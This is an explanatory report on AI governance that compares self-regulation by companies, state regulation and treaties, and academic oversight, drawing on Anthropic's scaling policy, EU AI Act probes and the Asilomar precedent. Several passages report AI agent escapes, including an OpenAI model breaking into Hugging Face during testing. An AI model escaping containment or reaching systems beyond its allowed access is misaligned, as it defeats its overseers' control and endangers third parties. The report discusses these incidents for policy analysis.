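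The experiment, which recruited participants through Prolific, can show how individuals react to a race, but it is much weaker evidence about companies. Participants spent about 20 minutes on the game with a few pounds at stake, had no shareholders, lawyers or reputation to consider, and could see their rival's every move. Companies take longer over such decisions and know less about what their rivals are doing. A setback in the game also hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment can't show how people treat risks to others. It modestly supports the idea that people respond to recklessness by becoming reckless themselves. Companies could also copy each other's caution, if one were willing to go first.

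### What companies promised, and what they did

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. These included letting outsiders test their models, sharing information about risks, and protecting model weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a stolen model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the companies on 30 yes-or-no questions about these commitments, using what they had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 per cent and Apple lowest at 13 per cent. On protecting model weights, the average was about 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

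These scores measure what companies disclosed, which may be less than what they did. Companies have good reasons to keep quiet about their security, and most of the commitments did not include a promise to publish anything. On the other hand, Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when a company's other conduct conflicted with them. The more basic problem is that the White House set up no way to monitor the commitments, and two years later the public still couldn't tell whether most companies had kept them.

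Twenty companies signed a further set of commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework, to define the level at which a severe risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level. By late 2025, eight of the 20 had published no framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

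*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against practices from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The comparison is harsh, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that adopted the best practices already in use at each of its peers would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median.

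The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is more recent and covers more than promises. For the July 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gave the leaders' scores as 2.66, 2.28 and 2.01 out of roughly four. The institute gave one B and four Fs for governance and accountability.

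The institute campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI and helped to fund the race experiment. Several of the reviewers are prominent critics of the industry, and they chose their own weights for the indicators, so another panel might have given higher grades. The ranking is probably more reliable than the grades. A wide gap between companies matters in itself, because self-regulation would have to work at xAI and Mistral as well as at Anthropic.

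### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

The Index's reviewers also complained that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous. Anthropic's case is the best documented. Its 2023 policy promised that if a model passed a certain level of capability, such as the ability to help make biological weapons, the company would put specified safeguards in place, and would stop training and deploying such models until it had done so.

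On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed the commitment to pause. Its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the precautions it would take regardless of its rivals from more demanding ones that it recommended to the whole industry but would not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic called the change a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. In the two-company race, this is the fear of pausing alone and being left with a payoff of 1. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that one executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead".

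Anthropic gave other reasons too. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing didn't prove that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were available before the results came in. Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as models grew more dangerous, but they had moved slowly. And it thought that one company might be unable to put some of the strictest safeguards in place alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

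The argument about competitors is reasonable, but every developer can use it, because each can point to a rival it trusts less. If they all use it, nobody pauses. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund note that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same level of capability without equivalent protections. They first reacted rather negatively to the change, but came to think that honesty about constraints was better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They still worried that other companies would copy the retreat without copying the regular risk reports that Anthropic introduced at the same time. Anthropic would also mostly be "grading its own homework", because outside review of those reports is compulsory only in narrow circumstances.

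Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. If all its serious competitors can make such an argument about their own models, it will delay until it matches them. This resembles the strategy of being careful for as long as the other company is. But it requires strong evidence of what competitors are doing. It also doesn't cover a close race in which some competitors are careless, which is when a promise is most needed.

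On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, declared in a public statement that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, weakening its safety commitments and lobbying for rules that served its own interests. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within days. Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?* adds that the organisers accused Anthropic of trying to weaken bills in California and New York.

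The signatories, who disagree about much else, include the economist Oliver Hart and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI to develop faster, and Igor Babuschkin, who co-founded the rival developer xAI. *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026), in the Brazilian business magazine Exame, notes that the statement is an accusation about the company's conduct, not a technical test of its models. It is doubtful that the statement deterred investors, since Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in the largest share offering on record. The company might have raised more without the statement, but the offering provides little evidence that reputation restrains developers.

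On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (WPXI) that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic had moved dozens of engineers from capabilities to safety and security work, with more than 100 other employees to follow, although smaller research projects continued. Anthropic's share price rose 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement.

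So the company that had dropped its promise to pause later delayed a model without any law requiring it to. Anthropic had stated in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose. An OpenAI spokesperson told the Associated Press in September that OpenAI, too, had recently paused training of its most advanced models. The simple race game predicts neither decision. Perhaps the companies expect to compete repeatedly, or perhaps investors now reward caution, though one day's share price is weak evidence for that. But a company that pauses voluntarily can resume when it likes, and Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough. He wrote in the same essay that only a law could make all developers comply.

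### Boards and trustees

Some companies have tried to restrain themselves through their corporate structure. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later placed its business under the non-profit's board, so that directors with no duty to maximise profit could overrule it. In November 2023, the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him were leaving the board. The board had complained of a lack of candour, so the episode is imperfect evidence of what would happen to a decision made on safety grounds. Still, the directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not keep him out, because employees and investors could take much of the company's value elsewhere.

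In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public mission against profit. OpenAI's non-profit kept about a quarter of the shares and the right to appoint directors. That gives it formal control, but not necessarily control over everyday safety decisions. The Future of Life Institute recommended removing the leadership's ability to override OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group.

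Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, and it has an independent group called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. According to Exame, the trust can elect a majority of the board even now that the public can buy shares. Since April 2026, the trustees have been able to request outside review of the company's risk reports and approve its choice of reviewers. If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that other developers' models already pose similar risks, both the board and the trustees must approve the report. Otherwise, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy decide and inform the trustees afterwards.

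The trustees have less say over the policy itself. The board can change it after consulting them, so if they had objected to dropping the pause commitment, their main recourse would have been to replace directors. A trust like this can help if a company's managers put profit before its mission. It helps less in a race, because trustees who care only about the mission may also conclude that falling behind a careless rival would be worse than dropping such a commitment.

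### Companies acting together

An industry body could change the race by telling companies what their rivals are doing or by punishing those that go fast. The Frontier Model Forum is the obvious candidate. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. It publishes technical reports on how to implement safety frameworks and lets its members share information about risks.

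Wang and colleagues found that the forum's six members had the six highest scores on the White House commitments, averaging 74 per cent, compared with 41 per cent for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that membership improved their scores, because the members include the largest developers and all six were among the first companies to sign. The comparison is also slightly circular, because one of the 30 questions was whether a company belonged to a body that shared information about risks, and forum membership was the main way to score on it.

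The forum could in principle do more by having each member deposit money and forfeit it for breaking a shared rule. A large enough deposit would work like the penalty in the two-company race. But the contract would bind only the companies that signed it. At the end of 2024, neither xAI nor any Chinese developer was a member, and a company that planned to go fast would have a strong reason not to join.

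A newer agreement has the same gap. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which creates no new legal requirements, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the whole system. The accord more directly addresses the problem of companies judging themselves than the 2023 commitments did. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, so each company can choose who examines it and how. Amazon and Microsoft executives attended the meeting but did not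 sign, according to the Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

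## Can governments govern AI alone?

The companies that signed the White House accord can each choose their own auditor because no law stops them. A government could pass a law that assigns an auditor to every developer in the country, including those that didn't sign. It could also refuse a licence to a company that wouldn't cooperate and prosecute one that lied. In the two-company race, any penalty above 1 made both companies careful as long as it applied to both, and a state can apply such a penalty to every company within its borders.

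Elected governments also have a better claim than companies to decide how much risk other people should bear, because voters can remove them. And they hold secrets that some tests require. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* argued that only governments could evaluate AI for national security purposes, because this takes access to very sensitive knowledge. To test whether a model gives good advice on building a nuclear weapon, for example, a tester has to know what good advice would look like.

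### Regulate it or own it

Ordinary regulation is the least drastic way for a state to govern AI alone. Chesterman described four forms in Just Security. A government can extend data protection law to cover AI, write separate rules for uses such as driverless cars and medical devices, pass one general law as the EU did, or regulate the chips that AI runs on. He expected the rules for particular uses to gain the most traction.

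Regulators don't have to keep up with the laboratories' research to set rules for AI. Kim (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Governance Vacuum*, gives the example of genetically modified crops. In the 1990s, governments decided which organisms could enter the food supply, how to assess the risks, and who had to prove that a crop was safe, without trying to match the biotechnology companies' research. Nuclear regulators similarly put the burden of proof on the operator, under a principle called "affirmative safety". Applied to AI, it would require developers to show that certain risks were below a set level before going ahead. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, and found those on domestic safety rules quite optimistic.

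Shifting the burden of proof is a good answer to the complaint that officials know too little, although someone in the agency still has to judge the proof. The crop comparison has a weakness, however, because Kim's regulators acted when products were released to the public, while the OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was involved.

A government could instead build the most capable AI itself, or take over the companies that do. The usual model is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A state monopoly would end the race between domestic companies, and officials would no longer have to ask a company what its models could do. But the state controlled nuclear research from early on, whereas AI is already in private hands. The government would probably also fail to keep its research secret. Hatz describes a 2022 study by the philosopher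 Toby Ord, which noted that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project. Ord concluded that key ideas about AI would leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos, so rivals would stay close behind and leave little time for safety research. The government would also be judging its own work, which is a large part of why people distrust self-regulation by companies.

### An atomic energy agency for AI

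Neither approach reaches a developer in another country, so some people want a treaty. Their model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries don't divert nuclear material from power stations into weapons. Chesterman proposed an equivalent for AI in 2021, and OpenAI's Sam Altman and the UN Secretary-General have since endorsed the idea. Under the IAEA's bargain, countries get help with the peaceful uses of nuclear technology in return for promising not to make weapons from it. An AI agency would share the benefits of AI on similar terms and enforce a few prohibitions, for example on AI that nobody could contain.

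Inspectors would have trouble knowing what to inspect, because a model is a file rather than a physical material found in particular places, like uranium. Supporters answer that training a frontier model takes many advanced chips, which only a few companies make. According to Hatz, Baker (2023) concluded that checking compliance might become no harder than it was for nuclear weapons if inspectors concentrated on hardware and governments prepared the methods in advance. But chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. And once somebody releases a trained model's weights, other people can copy them without the chips used to train it.

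American limits on chip exports to China suggest how leaky hardware controls can be. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes allegations that Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, helped get restricted chips to China. Chinese developers could also rent time on such chips in other countries, a loophole that the Commerce Department addressed only in November 2026. A treaty would have the advantage of China's agreement, but inspectors would still have to find the chips.

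Reaching that agreement may be harder than carrying out the inspections. According to Chatham House, a London research institute, the United States has no incentive to constrain its AI industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept outsiders examining confidential model weights. Nuclear history is also discouraging. In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union refused because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance. The Non-Proliferation Treaty succeeded two decades later, when each superpower could destroy the other and both wanted to keep the bomb from spreading. The governments that negotiated the IAEA also remembered Hiroshima. AI has had no comparable disaster, and the incidents of summer 2026 were alarming mostly for what they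 implied.

Chesterman's worry that international organisations give companies little role is probably less serious. The IAEA inspects privately owned reactors because the states where they are located have agreed to it. Governments could likewise agree to inspections of their AI companies, if they wanted to.

### What companies know and officials don't

Kim traces the shortage of public expertise to the way large language models began. The internet, by contrast, grew out of ARPANET, a Defense Department network that began in 1969 with computers at four universities. A defence agency set the research agenda, federal agencies defined the protocols, and universities did much of the building. When companies arrived in the 1990s, they built on foundations the state had designed. With large language models, a few companies laid the foundations themselves. Because the state was not involved, it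 lost influence over the technology and could no longer see where it was going.

This is fair for the language models of the past few years, but less so for the research behind them. Universities still led machine learning in 2014, and in 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on academic AI research outside defence, about as much as Google spent on DeepMind alone. The internet is also an awkward example for defenders of state-only governance, because the US government was involved from the start and several kinds of actor still ended up running the domain name system through ICANN.

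Companies now spend far more on AI than governments spend on overseeing it. Chatham House cites an estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion of capital investments in 2026, while the EU set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act. Governments don't need to match the spending of the companies they inspect, just as an aviation authority doesn't need to build airliners. But they do need enough money to run good tests, which are getting more expensive. AISI warned in July 2026 that low-budget tests can understate what a model could do in a cyberattack, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

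The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the best evidence that a government can catch up. It has more than 100 technical staff, £66 million a year, and priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion. Its chief technology officer once led OpenAI's governance team, and its chief scientist and research director have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. AISI tests leading models before their release. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

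Its American counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a unit of the Commerce Department that also evaluates advanced models. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House because of trouble coordinating with the department. Working closer to the president may help testers be heard faster, but it would also put them closer to people whose job is to keep America ahead in AI.

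Both institutes still need the companies, most clearly for access to their models. Regulators need this access too. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) reports that, two months before it was due to gain its enforcement powers, the European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to the Mythos model. Companies also know what happens to a model after its release. In GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*, Wallich, an AI safety specialist, said that some risks surface only once people are using a system, so evaluations lag behind.

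Governments also want to use companies' AI models as tools. Britain is spending £100 million on a laboratory to detect biological threats with AI, and another £65 million on related work. OpenAI and Anthropic will contribute up to £200 million in credits for using their models, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*. The companies presumably set the price of those credits, so comparing the sums probably overstates their contribution. Still, a ministry that relies on two companies for its defences may hesitate to fine either of them.

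Parliament could solve the access problem by making access compulsory. Chatham House observes that the British government promised to regulate AI but has concentrated on attracting American investment instead. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI's position as delicate while calls for regulation grow louder. AISI can test a model and publish its findings, but acting on them would require a regulator.

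### Acting too early or too late

Europe has such a regulator, and its first big case illustrates the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology is easy to control before its harms are known and hard to control afterwards. The EU finalised its AI Act in 2024 after years of negotiation and delayed enforcement of the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, before enforcement began.

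Collingridge advised keeping decisions flexible or reversible and worrying less about predicting harms. For AI, this would favour models that run on the developer's computers, since a regulator can order the developer to switch them off, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. So the decision that most affects later control may come at release, when regulators know least about the model.

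The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In October 2026 it began asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been, whether any had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments. Both had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

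The companies may have a defence, because the Act exempts some research and development, and some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't apply to a model still in testing. In Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official replied that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

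That reading would let the Commission punish an escape but not inspect the laboratory beforehand, when an inspection would be most useful. A stronger argument starts from Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks that arise from developing them. Bloomberg's sources hinted at this argument when they said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Commission has been able to ask questions so far despite the exemption, but no court has ruled on the issue, and the exemption could still prevent a fine.

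### The fear of losing the industry

The United States has far more leverage than the EU because most of the leading developers are American, but it has chosen to use little of it. In May 2026, President Trump was about to sign an order putting AI models through an extended government review when his adviser David Sacks talked him out of it in a last-minute call, according to Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI*. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was unhappy about this because he feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt the banks. Trump worried that the order would "get in the way of" American competitiveness, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026) recounts.

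The order Trump signed on 2 June invites developers to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before release. It expressly says that it doesn't create any mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes. Officials finished the testing framework in August but hadn't published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The accord with six companies followed, and Trump described the approach as "self-policing". In October he set up a group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, which has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

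The administration has meanwhile tried to stop states from passing their own AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, so the White House turned to other means, which Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and cut off some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would override conflicting state laws. None of these measures is a statute, and whether the executive can override state law without one is in dispute.

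Congress may settle whether states can add their own AI rules. The FRONTIER Act, a bill with one Republican and one Democratic sponsor, would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its original text would have barred states from adding requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, the Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. The United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law in early December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

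One administration's choices don't prove that states can't govern AI, and voters may have begun to change those choices. But the same fear has influenced governments with quite different politics. Chatham House notes that France and Germany lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for the most general models, citing competitiveness. Each government can reason that strict rules at home achieve little if the work moves to a more lenient country, much as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause. A large market like the EU can partly avoid this problem by regulating whatever companies sell there, wherever they built it, but a small country mostly can't.

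China is the usual example of a state strong enough to ignore its companies' objections. Between 2020 and 2023 it broke up technology companies in a campaign that wiped trillions of dollars off their market value and split Alibaba into six. Chesterman doubted that Washington or Brussels would accept such losses. The campaign shows that a determined government can overpower very large firms. It is much weaker evidence that such a government would make AI safe, because it targeted the power of internet giants, not dangerous models. The Chinese state also wants to lead in AI, so it may be unwilling to shut down developers even though it can. Chatham House reports that Chinese investment in the technology was set to grow by 48 per cent in 2025, to $98 billion.

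### When the government is the customer

Governments also have reason to want capable AI with few restrictions because their armed forces and security services use it. In early 2026, Anthropic and the US Defense Department were negotiating over a contract worth up to $200 million. The department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful purposes", but the company insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons.

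The talks broke down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply its technology. Days later, on 27 February, he instead designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label the government had historically reserved for foreign adversaries, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products. But the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was so deeply embedded in its systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*.

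Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reported that Lin found it hard to believe officials feared sabotage from a company whose products they had just proposed to requisition. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law. The court accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law didn't require a bad motive, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, though the ruling doesn't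 bar other federal agencies from using it.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon had a serious argument. If elected governments have the better claim to decide how much risk people should bear, it is odd for a supplier to decide what an army may do. The department also worried that a model might refuse an instruction during an operation and that people could die as a result. Lin agreed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she ruled out punishing a company for disagreeing in public.

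The dispute poses a problem for state-only governance because, unexpectedly, a private company was defending limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons while the government was trying to remove them. If the state had owned the model, there might have been no contract to argue about and no lawsuit to make the argument public.

The state can check itself through its courts, and one court did stop the executive, but the other deferred to it. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judges are likely to defer in this way more often as AI becomes more a matter of national security, which is also where the government's own interest in the technology is strongest.

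## Can universities and scientists govern AI alone?

Universities have less reason than companies to want a model released and less reason than defence ministries to want one without restrictions. Their researchers usually publish their methods so that others can repeat the work and look for mistakes, and an academic can make a career by showing that a famous result is wrong. Tenure, where it exists, protects professors whose findings annoy companies or ministers. Universities also train many of the people who later build AI models or inspect them for governments.

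Academics aren't neutral, since they want grants, citations and the freedom to study what interests them. They lose something when rules restrict research, just as companies do when they have to follow safety rules. The best evidence that academics can restrain themselves anyway comes from biology in the 1970s.

### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s, biologists learned to join DNA from different species, making what they called recombinant DNA. The biochemist Paul Berg made one of the first such molecules from a monkey virus and bacterial genes. His colleague Robert Pollack worried that tumour genes from the virus might get into *E. coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Berg couldn't rule this out and put off further experiments, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities,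 1973-1980*. Other scientists went ahead, and by the summer of 1973 they had put a working gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that summer asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the risks, and its president turned to Berg for help.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*, Berg's committee of molecular biologists met in April 1974 and recommended a temporary halt to the most dangerous experiments, an international conference, and an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded most of this research. The committee published its letter in the journal *Science* in July. No law required the halt and many scientists protested, but everyone observed it.

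In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists, to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA research. The scientists concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should resume under strict rules. The NIH issued these in July 1976, matching precautions to risk. Physical containment ranged from P1, ordinary good laboratory practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on the way out. Biological containment relied on weakened bacteria. At the middle level, only about one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive outside the laboratory, and at the highest level, researchers had to check this by feeding the bacteria to animals. Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly tied safeguards to levels of capability.

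The NIH could enforce the rules by withholding money. The National Library of Medicine also credits scientists' sense of professional duty and their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees. The rules could be amended, and within a few years experience suggested that the dangers were minimal. Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that scientists had done hundreds of millions of experiments over 30 years with no documented harm to public health.

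Scientists didn't achieve this impressive record alone. They identified the risk and drafted the principles, but a government agency issued the final rules and controlled the money. Because the danger turned out to be small, nobody knows whether the system would have contained a serious one.

### Would it work for AI?

Berg thought the public trusted the scientists because the people with most to lose from restrictions had raised the alarm themselves. They also acted before opposition became entrenched, and they had a selfish reason to agree, because otherwise someone else would have written the rules. Berg doubted that a similar conference could settle later disputes, such as the one over embryonic stem cells, because those disputes involved economic self-interest and deep conflicts of values.

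Many AI researchers joined the 2023 call for a six-month pause in training, but no leading developer stopped. Developers have a strong economic interest in continuing, and no funder has as much influence over them as the NIH had over biologists. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the US government spent about $20.4 billion on AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024. Private investment in American AI was $285.9 billion in 2025 alone, 14 times as much. A public funder that withheld grants today would mostly hurt the researchers least able to build a dangerous model.

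### Research has moved to companies

Academic institutions still released most machine-learning models in 2014. In 2025, industry produced 87 of the 95 notable models that Stanford HAI counted, and academia produced one. Industry and academia collaborated on five, and the other two came from elsewhere. The list is incomplete because the research organisation Epoch AI picks the models by hand for technical advances, citations or historical importance, but industry would probably still lead under a different selection.

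AI researchers haven't moved to industry as completely as model development has. In the early 2000s, about 20 per cent of new AI PhDs went into industry, according to Chesterman's 2023 essay in Just Security. In the United States and Canada, the share peaked at 77 per cent in 2022 and fell to 65 per cent in 2024. Over those two years, the number entering industry hardly changed, from 280 to 288, while the number taking academic jobs rose from 79 to 145. Stanford HAI argues that this challenges the idea of a "brain drain" from universities. However, the figures cover only new graduates, and a department that hires more of them may still lose expertise if senior professors leave.

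Computing power is much more lopsided. OpenAI alone spent about $16.3 billion on it in 2025, according to Epoch AI figures cited by Stanford HAI. *Survey of HPC in US Research Institutions* (2025), which covers more than 50 leading institutions, found that university computing clusters were growing by about 18 per cent a year and industrial ones by about 78 per cent. At those rates, university clusters would slightly more than double in five years, while industrial ones would grow about 18-fold.

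Academics also provide a smaller share of the advice that politicians hear than they used to. Stanford HAI found that their share of witnesses at AI hearings in the US Congress fell from 26 per cent in 2017–18 to 15 per cent in 2025, while industry's rose from 13 to 37 per cent. The number of academics still rose, because Congress called far more witnesses in 2025.

### Testing a model from outside

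Academics can do some useful safety research without a huge computer. They can design better tests, find errors in a company's statistics, and experiment on models whose weights anyone can download. They have more trouble finding out why a frontier model behaves as it does. Suppose a researcher suspects that one stage of training taught a model to deceive its users. The obvious experiment is to train the model with and without that stage and compare the results, but that requires a developer's computers and code. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without their training code and made the code open source for only four. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outsiders to reproduce results and check safety claims.

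The most common way to release a model in 2025 was through an application programming interface (API), which lets people send requests to a model on the company's computers. A researcher who uses an API sees the model's answers but not its internal workings. The company may update the model before anyone can repeat the experiment, and if the repeat gives a different result, it's hard to tell whether the original was wrong or the model has changed.

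A university that tests a public model does so after the developer has decided to release it. It also gets the version with safeguards, whereas AISI could test Mythos 5 without them. Academics can test earlier versions if a developer invites them, but then the developer chooses the researchers and sets the terms.

### Public computers and legal protection

Governments could give academics more computing power. The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which began as a pilot in January 2024 and connects researchers with computers, data and AI models from public and private providers. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the pilot served about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years. In September 2026 the US National Science Foundation announced $35 million over five years for a permanent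 operations centre. That money pays for running the programme and supporting its users, so it doesn't show how much computing power is available.

A better measure comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *The NAIRR Pilot* estimated the pilot's initial capacity at 3.77 exaFLOPS, or 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is equivalent to about 5,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. The FRONTIER Act's threshold, for comparison, is 10²⁶ operations. If every computer in the initial pilot had worked on one model at its theoretical top speed, reaching that number would have taken

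10²⁶ ÷ (3.77 × 10¹⁸) ≈ 2.65 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 307 days. Chips don't sustain their top speed during training. At 40 per cent of it, the job would have taken just over two years.

No team could have tried this anyway, because no single project would get all of the computing, according to CSET. The pilot has since gained partners, including Voltage Park, a company that promised a million hours of H100 time, according to NSF. That would keep 114 chips busy for a year, which is a lot of computing for a university laboratory. But by Stanford HAI's count, the world's AI chips were equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, which could do the same work in less than four minutes.

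NAIRR can be useful with less computing power than a frontier developer has, since testing a model takes far less computing than training one. However, its projects cover science, health and climate, so only some of its capacity goes to checking AI. It also relies on other sectors. NSF describes NAIRR as bridging a gap that "neither the private sector nor government can address alone", and universities evidently couldn't bridge it alone either.

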